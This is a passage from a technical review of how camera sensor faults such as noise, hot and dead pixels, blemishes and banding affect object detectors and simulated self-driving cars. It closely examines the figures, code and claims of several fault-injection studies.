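The leg in the earlier example is three pixels wide and yields 10 electrons per pixel, against 14 for the wall behind it, with noise of about 4.5 electrons in each pixel. If a denoiser averages nine neighbouring pixels along each row, the noise falls to about 1.5 electrons and the picture looks much smoother. But the average centred on the leg now includes six wall pixels, so the contrast falls from 4 electrons to 1.3. The leg stands out from the noise no better than before, and it is now blurred across eleven pixels.

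Modern denoisers are more selective than this, but they must still estimate which variations are noise. A detector that receives the original image can learn to do its own averaging over shapes that resemble legs, which it can't do if a denoiser has already removed the leg.

*Dirty Pixels* (Diamond, Sitzmann and colleagues, 2017) gives an early example. A classifier mistook a noisy picture of jelly beans for a library and, after conventional denoising, for a vending machine. The researchers then trained a denoiser together with the classifier. This denoiser left more noise in the picture than conventional denoising had, but it recovered the texture of the sweets, and the classifier identified them as confectionery.

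Restoration can also introduce false detail, because a network that has learned what typical images look like may fill a damaged area with something plausible but wrong. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Restore What Matters*, using long-range video of faces distorted by turbulent air. Restoring the video first raised one measure of recognition from 62.6 to 63.5 per cent, but lowered the share of searches in which the correct person appeared among the top 20 matches from 87.2 to 86.5 per cent. Training the restorer and the recogniser together improved both measures, to 64.1 and 87.4 per cent. Turbulence differs from sensor noise, and recognising a face requires finer detail than finding a person, so the result supports the argument only by analogy.

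Standard measures of picture quality predict detection accuracy poorly. Wang, Zhang and Lin (2025), in *Image Quality Assessment for Machines*, compared several of them with the performance of 75 vision models on degraded images. For object detection, the decibel score commonly used to judge denoisers had a rank correlation of only 0.22 with accuracy. SSIM, which compares image structure, reached 0.34. A model trained to predict how degradation affects machine vision reached 0.74.

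This weakness arises partly because some scenes are difficult even when the image is clean. When the researchers instead measured how far each detector's output moved from its clean-image output, the correlations rose to 0.37, 0.51 and 0.85. Human-oriented scores are therefore somewhat useful, but a team that chose a denoiser by its decibel score alone could easily choose the wrong one.

*UniISP* (2026) describes a single system that improved both the look of dark RAW images and detection on them. It trains one part to produce a pleasing picture, while another part passes features from the RAW data to the detector, so the detector doesn't have to rely on the picture alone.

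### What these methods cost

The Sony method requires a calibration for each sensor model, so a fleet with four kinds of camera needs four calibrations. A calibration done in a cool laboratory could be inaccurate for a camera in the heat behind a windscreen. The method also requires an ISP that can run in software during training, because the program alters the image before the ISP processes it. Yoshimura and colleagues therefore couldn't apply the method to their own elaborate ISP. They suggest building a software version of that ISP, which might combine its benefits with those of the method.

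In *Towards a General-Purpose Zero-Shot Synthetic Low-Light Image and Video Pipeline*, Lin, Morris and colleagues (2025) train a network to estimate noise from ordinary dark footage, which avoids laboratory calibration. The network estimates shot and read noise, as well as quantisation noise, stripes and repeating patterns. The team used four noise models to create dark versions of COCO and trained a small YOLOv11 detector on each. On real dark photographs, average precision (AP) was 18.5 with plain Gaussian noise, 25.2 with Poisson-Gaussian noise, 25.3 with an earlier learned model and 29.9 with the team's own model.

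This result supports training with realistic noise, but the test used only 16 scenes. The labels came from another YOLOv11 detector applied to clean photographs of the same scenes, so the score measures agreement with that detector, including its mistakes. The method also adds noise to finished images and does not reproduce the blotches that in-camera processing and compression create.

A shortage of labelled RAW images also limits training. Pais and colleagues note that RAW datasets such as PASCALRAW and LOD contain thousands of images, while ImageNet contains a million. Developers can convert ordinary labelled photographs into artificial RAW images. *RAW-Diffusion* (2024) did this with two driving datasets, Cityscapes and BDD100K, to supplement only 100 real training images from NOD. The converted images improved detection more than the original colour versions did.

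Detectors trained on one sensor may also fail on another. Liu and colleagues address this by adjusting the tone curve and colours of each image according to its distribution of RAW values. They trained and tested on a collection that included 10-bit to 24-bit images, where their method scored 35.3 at an IoU threshold of 0.5 and Dark-ISP scored 26.0. They say there is still no large multi-sensor dataset with balanced labels.

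Learned RAW processing also takes time. ILLRAW reduced the speed of Cascade R-CNN from 40.8 to 38.1 images per second. In tests by Liu and colleagues, a detector with Dark-ISP needed 20 milliseconds per image, compared with 7 for one that took RAW images directly. A camera delivering 30 images per second leaves 33 milliseconds to process each one.

Training for the dark may also reduce accuracy in daylight. The Sony test set contains only difficult scenes, so its results can't show such a loss. Detecting on RAW images does not seem to reduce daylight accuracy much. On AODRaw's clear daylight images, ILLRAW beat finished images by 5.7 points with Cascade R-CNN. In Liu and colleagues' tests on normally lit PASCALRAW images, Dark-ISP scored 89.4 and the conventional ISP scored 89.6. For noise-aware training, it is sensible to leave some training images unaltered, as Rusak and colleagues did,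 and to score the detector separately on ordinary daytime scenes.

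## Defective pixels and fixed patterns in car and spacecraft cameras

Sony's noise calibration leaves out errors that stay in the same place from frame to frame. Training a detector on random noise may therefore not expose it to a bright dot that never moves or a dark line across every image. Cameras correct many of these defects before the image reaches the detector, but new ones appear throughout a camera's life.

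### How pixels fail

Some pixels are defective when the sensor leaves the production line. A broken transistor can leave a pixel stuck at black, full brightness or a level in between, however much light it receives. Manufacturers find most of these pixels in final tests and add them to the camera's defect map.

Hot pixels develop later. Meneses, a member of Glenn Chapman's research group at Simon Fraser University in Canada, attributes them mainly to cosmic rays in *What Creates Noticeable Defects on Digital Imagers?* (2021). A fast neutron damages the silicon crystal, and the damaged photodiode then leaks current. The pixel still responds to light, but the leakage adds to its signal:

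output = m(R_light × T + R_dark × T + b)

T is the exposure time and m is the gain. R_light and R_dark are the rates at which light and leakage add to the signal, and b is a constant offset. In a healthy pixel, R_dark and b are close to zero. About 70 per cent of the hot pixels the group found in commercial cameras had a significant offset. Meneses also reports that the group never found a truly stuck pixel in thousands of tests. The pixels that looked stuck were hot pixels with very large leakage or offset.

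A defective pixel that is too faint to notice in daylight can become a bright dot on a warm night. If a pixel leaks 3,000 electrons per second, it adds only three electrons during a daytime exposure of 1/1,000 second, when the signal may be several thousand. In a night exposure of 1/30 second it adds 100, ten times the signal from the dark coat in the earlier examples. The higher gain used at night brightens the pixel further, and heat increases the leakage.

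Subtracting the average leakage does not fully repair a leaky pixel because the leaked electrons arrive at random. If 100 electrons leak on average, they add shot noise of 10 electrons, as much as the whole signal from the coat. Replacing the pixel's value with an estimate from neighbouring pixels usually works better.

### How quickly hot pixels accumulate

Chapman's group has counted hot pixels in more than 30 cameras over about 15 years, using images taken in complete darkness. Chapman, Thomas and colleagues (2013), in *Empirical formula for rates of hot pixel defects*, fitted a power law to the results. With later data from phones, the formula for CMOS sensors, the type in most modern cameras, became

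D = 10^(−1.12) × S^(−3.15) × ISO^0.522

D is the number of new hot pixels per square millimetre per year, and S is the width of a pixel in micrometres. Doubling the ISO setting raises the count by 44 per cent because the higher gain makes weaker leaks visible, not because it damages the sensor.

The table applies the formula to an eight-megapixel sensor at ISO 1600. It assumes a constant rate over the camera's life, which is close to what Chapman, Thomas and colleagues (2014) report in *Improved correction for hot pixels in digital imagers*.

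| Pixel width | Sensor area | New hot pixels per mm² per year | New hot pixels per year | Total after 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 µm | 128 mm² | 0.05 | 6 | 87 |
| 3 µm | 72 mm² | 0.11 | 8 | 121 |
| 2 µm | 32 mm² | 0.40 | 13 | 193 |
| 1 µm | 8 mm² | 3.57 | 29 | 428 |

Halving the pixel width multiplies the defect rate per square millimetre by nearly nine. But a sensor with the same number of pixels then has a quarter of the area, so its total defect rate rises by a factor of 2.2.

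These figures are rough estimates for a car. The group measured consumer cameras, and its published list includes none with pixels between 1.55 and 4.29 micrometres, a range that covers many automotive sensors. The formula also has no term for temperature. The rate could be much higher in space, where no atmosphere blocks the radiation.

Even 193 hot pixels on an eight-megapixel sensor are only about one pixel in 41,000, but two close together do more harm than two far apart because their effects can merge. Chapman, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Image degradation from hot pixel defects with pixel size shrinkage*, calculated that 128 hot pixels in a 20-megapixel camera give a 4 per cent chance that two lie within the same five-by-five square. The chance grows with the square of the number of defects and falls as the number of pixels rises, so 193 hot pixels on the smaller sensor would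 give a chance of about one in five. The paper's estimate is that a camera with 4-micrometre pixels would reach 128 defects in 1.4 years at ISO 6400, but the formula above gives nearly four years.

### Setting a limit with EMVA histograms

A buyer who wants to limit the number of defective pixels can use the histograms that EMVA 1288 requires. One uses averaged dark images, and another uses averaged images at half saturation. The vertical scale is logarithmic, so a single outlier remains visible among millions of normal pixels.

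A second, accumulated histogram shows what share of the pixels deviates from the mean by at least a given amount. The user can draw a rectangle, which EMVA calls a stop band, on this histogram and reject any sensor whose curve enters it. Suppose the user of a two-megapixel camera will accept up to 20 pixels, or 0.001 per cent of the total, that deviate by more than 50 levels. The rectangle then starts at 50 levels on the horizontal axis and 0.001 per cent on the vertical axis.

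The result applies only to the exposure time, gain and temperature of the test. At a gain of 0.1 levels per electron, the pixel that leaks 3,000 electrons per second deviates by 0.3 levels in an exposure of 1/1,000 second and by 10 levels in 1/30 second, so it could pass a test at the shorter exposure and fail one at the longer. The standard does not yet cover the variation in dark current between pixels, a measure that would describe this defect directly.

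The histogram also discards each pixel's position. Twenty scattered hot pixels and a solid block of twenty produce the same histogram, although the block is much harder to correct.

### From one hot pixel to a coloured patch

Suppose a camera photographs a dark grey wall. Every healthy pixel reads 20, but one hot red pixel reads 220. The table shows the red values after the simplest form of demosaicing, with and without correction. Green and blue remain at 20 everywhere.

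| Pixels | Red, uncorrected | Red, corrected before demosaicing |
|---|---|---|
| The hot pixel | 220 | 20 |
| The four beside, above and below it | 120 | 20 |
| The four diagonal neighbours | 70 | 20 |

The hot pixel was 200 levels too bright, but the errors across the nine-pixel patch added up to 800 levels. A green hot pixel affects only four neighbours, each at a quarter of its strength, because green measurements are closer together.

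To correct the defect, the camera takes the median of the eight nearest red pixels, which lie two rows or columns away. The median is 20, so the camera replaces 220 with 20 and no patch forms. Further defects affect the median less than the mean. If one of the eight neighbours were also hot, the median would still be 20, but the mean would be 45.

Other processing can spread an uncorrected error further. Meneses found that one hot red pixel altered 36 pixels with a more elaborate demosaicing method. Medium JPEG compression after simple demosaicing spread the error over four blocks of 64 pixels each, although most of the changes were slight.

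The sensor maker onsemi notes in *Evaluating Functional Safety in Automotive Image Sensors* (2018) that advanced algorithms can detect objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels. An uncorrected patch would cover about a tenth of such an object. The paper argues that single errors, and certainly clusters, might affect identification, but it does not measure the effect.

### Where correction fails

Some cameras also search for defects missing from the map while they are running. One simple rule flags any pixel much brighter than all eight of its same-colour neighbours. Two neighbouring red pixels that are both hot would escape this rule, since neither is much brighter than the other. Comparing each pixel with the median of its neighbours would catch both. But if four of the eight neighbours were hot, the median would be 120, and the camera would replace the pixel's value with another wrong value.

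The first rule also misses a failed column, because the pixels above and below each bad one are equally bad. Even when the column's location is known, the camera can only estimate the missing values. If the column runs down the middle of the pedestrian's leg, which is three pixels wide, the nearest red measurements to the left and right both fall on the wall. Median correction therefore gives the leg the wall's red values. The columns on either side still show the leg in other colours, but with less contrast.

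Intermittent defects may not appear during calibration. If the camera does add these pixels to its defect map, it also discards their good readings. Some bright dots last for only one frame, because a cosmic ray can deposit charge without causing lasting damage. Meneses cites counts of 300 to 500 such events per square centimetre in 1,000 dark exposures of 30 seconds each. At that rate, an eight-megapixel sensor with 3-micrometre pixels would record one event roughly every 100 seconds. A defect map cannot list these events in advance, but a system that compares successive frames could ignore them.

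The same search can also erase real detail from the image. The tail lamp of a distant motorcycle might brighten a single red pixel from 20 to 220, like the hot pixel on the wall, and correction would then remove the lamp. A lens usually spreads a point of light over several pixels, so checking the green neighbours too would help distinguish a lamp from a hot pixel. A lamp also tends to move across the image, while a hot pixel stays in the same place. A stored map is safer because it erases the lamp only when the lamp's image falls on a listed pixel.

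Searching every frame for defective pixels takes considerable computing power. At 30 frames per second, comparing each pixel of an eight-megapixel image with its eight neighbours requires almost two billion comparisons per second. According to onsemi, a car's main processor may be unable to detect some faults, such as noise outside the specified limits. The company, which sells sensors with built-in checks, recommends using them.

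### Valeo's test of manufacturing blemishes

Camera manufacturers must decide which defects are serious enough to justify scrapping a camera. In *Impact of Blemish Artefacts on Object Detection Models in Autonomous Driving*, Augustine, Schwab and colleagues (2024) tried to base that decision on an object detector's performance. The researchers, from the car-parts supplier Valeo and the technical university in Ingolstadt, studied blemishes, which are the shadows of dust trapped on the sensor during production. The pixels underneath still work but receive less light.

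The team simulated a blemish by darkening a round spot in an image. The darkening at a distance r from the centre, measured relative to the spot's width, is

f(r) = Q × exp(−(r²/2)^P)

Q is the darkening at the centre. P controls the edge. A value of 1 gives an ordinary Gaussian spot, and higher values give a flatter centre with a sharper edge. The team compared a simulated blemish with a real one and found no significant difference in their brightness values. This is weak evidence that the simulation is realistic, because the comparison used fewer than 100 pixels from each blemish and could have detected only a large mismatch.

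The detector, a medium-sized model called YOLOv5m, was trained on 70,000 clean street images from the BDD100K dataset, so it could not learn to ignore blemishes. Even on clean test images, it missed 31 per cent of cars and 51 per cent of people.

A stress test placed a blemish on every labelled object. The blemishes were 5 to 50 pixels wide and darkened the image by 10 to 90 per cent. Those up to 10 pixels wide made no noticeable difference. Even 50-pixel blemishes lowered mAP by only about 0.1 per cent when they darkened the image by 10 per cent. The most severe blemishes raised the share of missed objects by 12.8 percentage points, which for cars would mean an increase from about 31 to 44 per cent.

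The researchers then proposed limits for objects of different sizes, treating a change of about 1 per cent in mAP or missed objects as acceptable. Each group in the table contains a quarter of the objects.

| Area of object in image | Critical diameter | Critical darkening |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 304 pixels | 20 pixels | 10% |
| 304 to 811 pixels | 20 pixels | 30% |
| 811 to 2,947 pixels | 20 pixels | 30% |
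| Over 2,947 pixels | 50 pixels | 90% |

A circle 20 pixels wide has an area of 314 pixels, enough to cover almost any object in the smallest group. For the largest objects, the limits match the most severe blemish tested, which changed either score by no more than 1 per cent.

Small objects are more vulnerable to blemishes, but a randomly placed blemish seldom lands on one. When the team placed as many random points as there were objects, the points hit 0.1 per cent of the objects in the smallest size group and 11.3 per cent of those in the largest. These figures understate how often a blemish would touch a small object, because a blemish is wider than a point. A circle 20 pixels wide touches an object of 17 by 17 pixels more than four times as often as the circle's centre lands on it.

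A more realistic test scattered dark blemishes at random until they covered a set share of the image. At 1 per cent coverage, missed objects increased by 0.4 to 1.2 per cent over ten trials, and mAP fell by at most 0.31 per cent. The paper's worked example mistakenly equates 0.01 per cent of an image with 1 per cent. The experiment probably did not have the same error, since its highest setting would then have covered the whole image.

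These results suggest that scrapping every camera with a small, faint blemish would be wasteful. The paper does not report Valeo's factory limits, so the results don't show whether those limits matched the harm to detection. Valeo would also save money by scrapping fewer cameras.

Placing blemishes at random in single images may underestimate the risk on the road. A real blemish stays in the same place from frame to frame, and on a straight road distant vehicles keep appearing near the same point in the image. A blemish there could hide one distant vehicle after another, or the same vehicle for many frames. The pooled scores could also mask a larger effect on people, who were harder to detect than cars even in clean images.

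The study gives indirect evidence about dead pixels. If a dark spot 10 pixels wide makes no noticeable difference, a few isolated dead pixels probably don't either, at least for this detector. Hot pixels are less comparable to such a spot because they are bright, sharp-edged and, after demosaicing, coloured.

### Broken pixels on a simulated comet

Spacecraft cameras face stronger radiation, and nobody can replace them. Gallon, Schiemenz and colleagues from Delft University of Technology and Airbus created a dataset for training models to recognise camera faults, described in *Addressing Camera Sensors Faults in Vision-Based Navigation* (2025). They worked on Astrone KI, a project for a spacecraft that would use cameras to move around the surface of a comet or asteroid.

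The cameras on two earlier missions, Cassini and OSIRIS-REx, developed many defective pixels, but engineers corrected them through in-flight calibration and they caused no critical problem. On OSIRIS-REx, however, more than three broken pixels close together could lead to errors in detecting objects on the asteroid's surface. Gallon and colleagues also point to evidence that neighbouring defects occur more often than they would by chance, so calculations that assume random positions may underestimate the risk.

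The team rendered 1,024 by 1,024 pixel images of the comet 67P/Churyumov-Gerasimenko and added the faults to them, using the following ranges for broken pixels and lines.

| Fault | Number per image | Brightness, from 0 to 255 |
|---|---|---|
| Broken pixels | 10 to 150 | 0 to 255 |
| Trails from broken pixels (CCD only) | One per broken pixel | 0 to 65 |
| Broken lines | 1 to 5 | 0 or 255 |

The program also alters the pixels next to each broken one to imitate demosaicing. The trails occur only in CCDs, an older type of sensor that moves charge from pixel to pixel until it reaches the readout circuit. They form because charge that passes through a leaking pixel picks up some of the leakage. Broken lines represent failures in the readout electronics and can cross the whole image.

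The dataset contains 5,000 images with broken pixels and lines, dust, stray light, darkened edges or blur, sometimes in combination. A separate mask for each type of fault marks the affected pixels. The mission's length and radiation dose are still unknown, so the researchers chose the number of broken pixels to provide enough training examples. The dataset therefore can't show how often such faults would occur in flight.

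The study also does not show how well a model can detect broken pixels, because the team did not train or test one. Accuracy would be a misleading score for such a model, since even 150 broken pixels, each with four affected neighbours, make up only 0.07 per cent of an image. A model that labelled every pixel healthy would be 99.9 per cent accurate and find no faults. Recall and IoU for the fault class would reveal this failure.

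Some of the faults are also impossible to see, because a black pixel or line looks the same as the black sky around it, though the mask still marks it as broken. A sequence of images could reveal the fault when the comet passes behind it, but the dataset's images are unrelated views. A model trained on them can't use the clearest sign of a permanent defect, which is that it stays in place while the scene moves.

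### Stripes and infrared cameras

Even faint stripes could make the pedestrian's leg harder to find. In the earlier example, comparing the leg (3 pixels wide and 4 electrons darker than the wall) with an equal area of wall beside it gave an SNR of 3.7. If the columns also have permanent offsets with a standard deviation of 1 electron, they add an error of √(1/3 + 1/3), or 0.8 electrons, to the comparison, and the SNR falls to 3.0. A taller leg would average out more of the random noise but none of the column error. Row offsets would cancel, because both areas span the same rows. Column patterns should therefore be worse for upright figures, and row patterns for horizontal edges such as kerbs.

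This calculation shows why stripes could matter, but it does not replace testing a detector. Augustine and colleagues tested only round shadows, and the lines in the spacecraft dataset are completely black or white, except for the CCD trails.

Correction is also less reliable for stripes than for single pixels. Each pixel in a faint stripe is well within the normal range, so a rule that looks for outliers will miss it. A guide from the camera maker Adimec, *ccd vs cmos image artifacts to consider with cmos image sensors*, describes column and line noise as harder to correct than simple pixel defects because it depends on the image content. A map recorded in darkness would not capture such a pattern.

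Infrared cameras could be more vulnerable to fixed patterns. In uncooled ones, incoming infrared radiation slightly warms each pixel, and the pixels' responses drift apart as the camera's own temperature changes. Many of these cameras recalibrate by briefly closing a shutter to measure the pattern again, which interrupts the video. Because the responses can drift apart again afterward, a test soon after recalibration may overstate how well the camera works later in the drive.

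For visible-light cameras, Ceccarelli and Secci provide more direct evidence, having injected dead pixels and banding into driving images.

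## Camera faults injected into driving software: the Florence experiments

Ceccarelli and Secci, of the University of Florence, set out to list the ways a car's camera can fail and measure how much each failure matters. They knew of no earlier study that combined such a list with software to reproduce the faults. Their paper, published online in March 2022, reports two fault-injection experiments, in which they deliberately damaged images to see how driving software would respond. In the first, six object detectors processed damaged street photographs. In the second, a simulated car with a damaged camera drove through a town.

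### Listing the faults

The researchers built their list with failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a method from reliability engineering. An engineer divides a product into components and asks how each one could fail, what would cause the failure and how it would affect the product's output. The engineer then rates each failure's risk from its probability and severity, and addresses the riskiest first.

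An FMEA of a camera's five parts, checked against published work, produced a list of 26 failures. Each entry names the component, what it receives and what it delivers. In the entry for a dead pixel, for example, the image sensor receives light and delivers an altered RAW image. When noise reduction is missing, the ISP receives a RAW image and delivers an altered picture. When water gets into the camera body, no image comes out.

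Ceccarelli and Secci could not rate the risks because they had no data on how often each fault occurs. Their experiments measure only severity, so even a severe fault might be too rare to matter.

They simulated 15 of the 26 faults. They left out those that produce no image, those with no single definite effect (such as heat), and a few that are very rare or did not apply to their cameras. They also merged faults that look alike, such as dust on the sensor and dirt on the lens.

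### Six detectors on damaged photographs

The photographs came from KITTI, the driving dataset that Dong and colleagues also used. The researchers varied the strength and pattern of the 15 faults to produce 130 settings. Four of the detectors use a single camera and processed 480 images under each setting. The other two, DSGN and Disp R-CNN, compare the views from a pair of cameras to estimate distance. They processed 500 image pairs, with the fault in only one camera.

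The score was average precision (AP) for cars, with a required intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.7. The table shows some of the results, including the worst for dead pixels and banding (a pattern of faint parallel lines).

| Fault | Detector | AP, clean | AP with fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 dead pixels | ResNet50 | 88 | 84 |
| Banding | ResNet50 | 88 | 84 |
| Lens flare | FastBox | 87 | 60 |
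| Lens flare | SqueezeDet+ | 89 | 57 |
| Blur over 10 by 10 pixels | All six | – | 60 or less |
| Colour removed | The four single-camera detectors | – | Below 10 |

The dead-pixel settings ranged from one black pixel to 500, and also included one dead column and a set of three dead lines. A KITTI image is about 1,242 by 375 pixels, so 500 dead pixels are about one in 930. The same proportion of an eight-megapixel sensor would be about 8,600 pixels, whereas the hot-pixel formula from Chapman's group predicts 193 defects on such a sensor after 15 years if its pixels are 2 micrometres wide.

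Even the four-point loss may be partly due to chance. A dead column raised Disp R-CNN's score for three-dimensional boxes from about 58 to 63, although it is very unlikely to have made the cars easier to see. Ceccarelli and Secci found no systematic benefit from any fault and attributed most such improvements to small fluctuations.

The Florence experiments imitated missing noise reduction by adding noise at ten strengths, and average precision (AP) fell as the noise increased. Blur greatly impaired detection even though a person could still make out the cars. Uncorrected chromatic aberration, which leaves coloured fringes around objects, also generally caused severe losses, including in the two-camera detectors.

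Removing colour lowered the scores surprisingly far, given that a car in a greyscale photograph keeps its shape and most of its contrast. DSGN's score for ordinary boxes fell by only 3 per cent, but the fault affected only one of its two cameras. Disp R-CNN failed to run on the greyscale images, which suggests that the file format may have caused some of the loss. The researchers chose detectors whose output they could inspect, to check whether low scores came from wrong detections or from processing errors. None of the six detectors was trained on images with altered colours, which may also explain part of the loss.

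The test scored only cars, so it can't show whether a dead column of pixels would hide a distant pedestrian. The small effect of dead pixels is reassuring mainly for larger objects in daylight.

### 2,700 simulated drives

A still photograph can't show whether a missed object leads to a crash, so Ceccarelli and Secci ran their second experiment in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They used a 2019 driving model that relies on one camera. Every tenth of a second, the model receives a 384-by-160-pixel image and the car's speed, and plots five points along the path ahead. A controller turns these points into steering, throttle and braking commands. The car had no LiDAR or second camera to compensate for a fault.

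The researchers prepared 150 drives through a small town with 50 other vehicles and 30 pedestrians. Fifty drives followed a straight road, fifty included one turn and fifty were longer "navigation" routes with several turns. The weather was clear at noon, wet and cloudy at noon, or heavy rain at sunset. A drive failed if the car hit something or took longer than the route would take at an average of 10 km/h.

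The Florence researchers ran the same 150 drives with clean images and then with each of 17 fault settings, applying the fault to every frame. The total was 2,700 drives, equivalent to about 80 hours on the road. The car had four collisions with clean images, five with one dead pixel and six with banding.

These drives come from a larger experiment that covered 31 fault settings in 4,800 drives. Secci and Ceccarelli reported it in *On failures of RGB cameras and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020), and their code library, *Python Image Failures*, includes the success rates. The table shows some of these rates as percentages of the 50 drives of each type.

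| Fault | Straight road | One turn | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Banding | 100 | 96 | 90 |
| 1 dead pixel | 98 | 100 | 90 |
| 50 dead pixels | 98 | 98 | 80 |
| 200 dead pixels | 100 | 100 | 74 |
| 1,000 dead pixels | 100 | 98 | 74 |
| 1 dead column | 100 | 98 | 82 |
| 5 dead lines | 96 | 90 | 52 |
| 10 dead lines | 94 | 98 | 70 |
| Missing noise reduction, weaker noise | 100 | 98 | 76 |
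| Missing noise reduction, stronger noise | 90 | 40 | 16 |
| Colour removed | 98 | 98 | 74 |
| Blur over 12 by 12 pixels | 82 | 40 | 6 |
| Completely black image | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The straight road is a weak test, because a car whose camera image was completely black still finished 12 per cent of those drives by going straight ahead. The differences are much clearer on the navigation routes.

The stronger noise and the blur were far more dangerous than dead pixels. The percentages in the 2020 paper work out to 51 collisions in 150 drives with the stronger noise and 85 with the blur. Across the faults, most collisions happened while the car was turning, and it could generally still avoid a vehicle directly in front. The faults therefore seem to have disrupted the planned path before they hid large objects nearby.

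All four single-camera detectors scored zero when the researchers simulated missing demosaicing, but the zeros probably reflect a change in image size more than the missing colour reconstruction. The program that created the fault doubled the width and height of the image, which Ceccarelli and Secci say prevented some detectors from processing it. In the driving simulator, they shrank the image back to its original size, and the car completed 78 per cent of the navigation drives.

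### Were 200 dead pixels harmless?

Ceccarelli and Secci first call the driving model "robust" to 200 dead pixels. Later in the same paper, they cite the model's collisions with this fault as evidence that faults with small visual effects can alter its decisions.

Both statements have some support. The car completed every straight drive and every one-turn drive, and did far better than with the blur. But on the navigation routes, failed drives rose from 5 to 13 out of 50. Some of these were timeouts, in which the car typically stopped and did not start again. Together, the success rates and the collision figures for each kind of weather imply 6 to 13 collisions, compared with 4 on clean images.

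A difference of eight drives could still be due to chance. If the drives were independent and the dead pixels had no effect, a gap at least this large would appear about 7 per cent of the time. The downward trend in the table makes a real effect more likely, since success fell from 90 per cent with one dead pixel to 80 per cent with 50 and 74 per cent with 200. Repeating the clean drives several times would have shown how much the results vary without any fault.

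In the earlier paper, Secci and Ceccarelli based their warning on 50 dead pixels instead of 200. That evidence is weaker, because the car failed only five more navigation drives than with clean images. The position of the pixels may also matter. If the released example scripts match the experiment, the 50 pixels all lie in the upper 86 rows of the frame, while the 200 extend almost to the bottom, where the road just ahead appears.

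The 2020 paper also suggests that dead pixels did less harm under a cloudy sky. With 1,000 dead pixels, the car had only one collision in 51 drives in wet, cloudy weather. However, collisions were so rare in the drives with dead pixels that one or two more would have changed the ranking of the faults.

The 200 dead pixels probably made this car somewhat less reliable on difficult routes. They may have more than doubled the number of failed navigation drives, so "robust" is too strong a word. The result is also a poor guide to how a real camera with 200 dead pixels would perform, because of how the researchers inserted the fault.

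### How realistic the faults were

The researchers added every fault to finished images, so an injected dead pixel is a single black dot. In a real camera, demosaicing could spread the defect to neighboring pixels, or pixel correction could remove it.

The simulator's images are small, so each dot is much more severe than one dead photodiode, which made the test very demanding in this respect. An eight-megapixel camera has about 130 pixels for every pixel in a 384 by 160 frame. If the system averaged them to shrink the picture, one dead photodiode would darken one pixel of the smaller picture by less than 1 per cent. It would take a cluster of about 130 dead photodiodes to make that pixel completely black, and 200 such clusters would contain about 26,000.

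In other respects the experiment was too easy. The injected pixels were black, but Meneses reports that defects that develop in use are mainly hot pixels, which are bright. The drives also took place at noon or sunset, not at night, when hot pixels and sensor noise are worst.

The banding may have been too faint to be a serious test. *Python Image Failures* creates it by blending a striped picture into the camera image, and the recommended weight for the stripes in the code comments is 2 or 5 per cent. At those weights, the stripes can make two points differ by at most about 5 or 13 brightness levels out of 255. This is a small difference on a sunlit road, but at night, when the camera raises its gain, stripes could be as strong as the contrast between a dark coat and the wall behind it.

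The simulation of missing noise reduction is the least realistic of the three. The 2020 paper describes it as speckle noise, which grows in proportion to brightness and so has little effect in the shadows, where sensor noise does the most harm.

The released code departs even further from sensor noise. For each colour value, it draws a random number from a Gaussian distribution and drops the decimals. It then multiplies the colour value by this whole number and adds the product to the original. The stronger setting has a standard deviation of 1, with these results:

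- About 68 per cent of the draws lie between −1 and 1 and become 0, so the colour value does not change.
- About 14 per cent become 1, which doubles the colour value. If the result exceeds 255, it wraps around and comes out darker than the original.
- Another 14 per cent become −1. The code stores them in a format without negative numbers, where −1 normally turns into 255 on an ordinary PC, and the calculation then gives a colour value of exactly 0.
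- The remaining 4 per cent or so produce larger changes.

If the experiments used this code, they tested something close to impulse noise. The weaker setting would alter about 5 per cent of colour values. The stronger one would alter about 32 per cent, which is more than the harshest impulse noise in ImageNet-C. The car's failure under the stronger setting would therefore be weak evidence of how it would drive with a real camera whose denoiser has stopped working.

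Training may also have influenced the results. The driving model's developers had trained it on images with missing pixels, which resemble dead pixels, and on images with blur, Gaussian noise and altered colours. Such training can't explain the detector results, because none of the six detectors had it and they still lost at most four points. Training on blur also did not protect the driving model from the strong blur in the experiment. The car still finished 74 per cent of navigation drives with missing colour, and training may have helped, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

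Ceccarelli and Secci suggest that training on altered images might help, but acknowledge that their results are insufficient to show this. Atif et al. tested the idea on traffic signs in *Tolerate Failures of the Visual Camera With Robust Image Classifiers*, comparing classifiers trained only on ordinary images with classifiers also trained on images with injected camera faults.

All the models in the Florence study date from 2020 or earlier. A newer model that works with larger images might be less sensitive to single pixels, but it might also rely more on fine detail, so its sensitivity would have to be tested.

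Prabhakar, Girnar and Kusari wrote in *Fractured Glass, Failing Cameras* (2026) that there was still no rigorous method for generating camera faults. They simulated the physics of cracking glass and laid the cracks over driving images, and did the same with photographs of real broken glass. They compared the images statistically and concluded that the simulated cracks resembled real ones. However, a fault that looks realistic can still affect a detector differently from a real one.

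The detection scores did not agree as well. The table shows AP for cars at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

| Dataset and detector | Clean | Real cracks | Simulated cracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, YOLOv8 | 59.0 | 50.7 | 57.7 |
| BDD100K, Pyramid Vision Transformer | 80.4 | 70.1 | 56.8 |

The simulation understated the harm on KITTI and greatly overstated it on BDD100K. The scores themselves also seem unreliable, because real cracks apparently raised AP for pedestrians on KITTI from 25.6 to 69.7, which broken glass can't plausibly do. The Florence study did not compare a detector's scores on injected pixel faults with its scores on images from a defective camera, so the size of any error from simulating the faults is unknown.

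### Random defects and chosen pixels

Ceccarelli and Secci warn that their results for dead pixels may not apply to other models, citing research on deliberate attacks in which altering a few pixels in strategic positions made a classifier fail. An attacker can try many positions and colours on a particular image and keep the most damaging change, whereas manufacturing faults and cosmic rays damage pixels independently of the model.

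Suppose blackening any one of six particular pixels in a 384 by 160 frame would make the model fail. A single dead pixel in a random position has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being one of the six. With 200 dead pixels in random positions, the chance that at least one is among the six is about 2 per cent. An attacker who can test every position will always find one. A successful attack therefore proves that a harmful pixel exists, but not that a random defect is likely to hit it.

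A permanent defect, however, is present in every frame. At ten frames per second, an hour's drive contains 36,000 frames. If a dead pixel had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an error in each frame, it would cause three or four errors in that hour. These might occur in a row, because successive frames are similar. Consecutive errors would be more dangerous than isolated ones, because a system that compares frames can ignore a single odd result.

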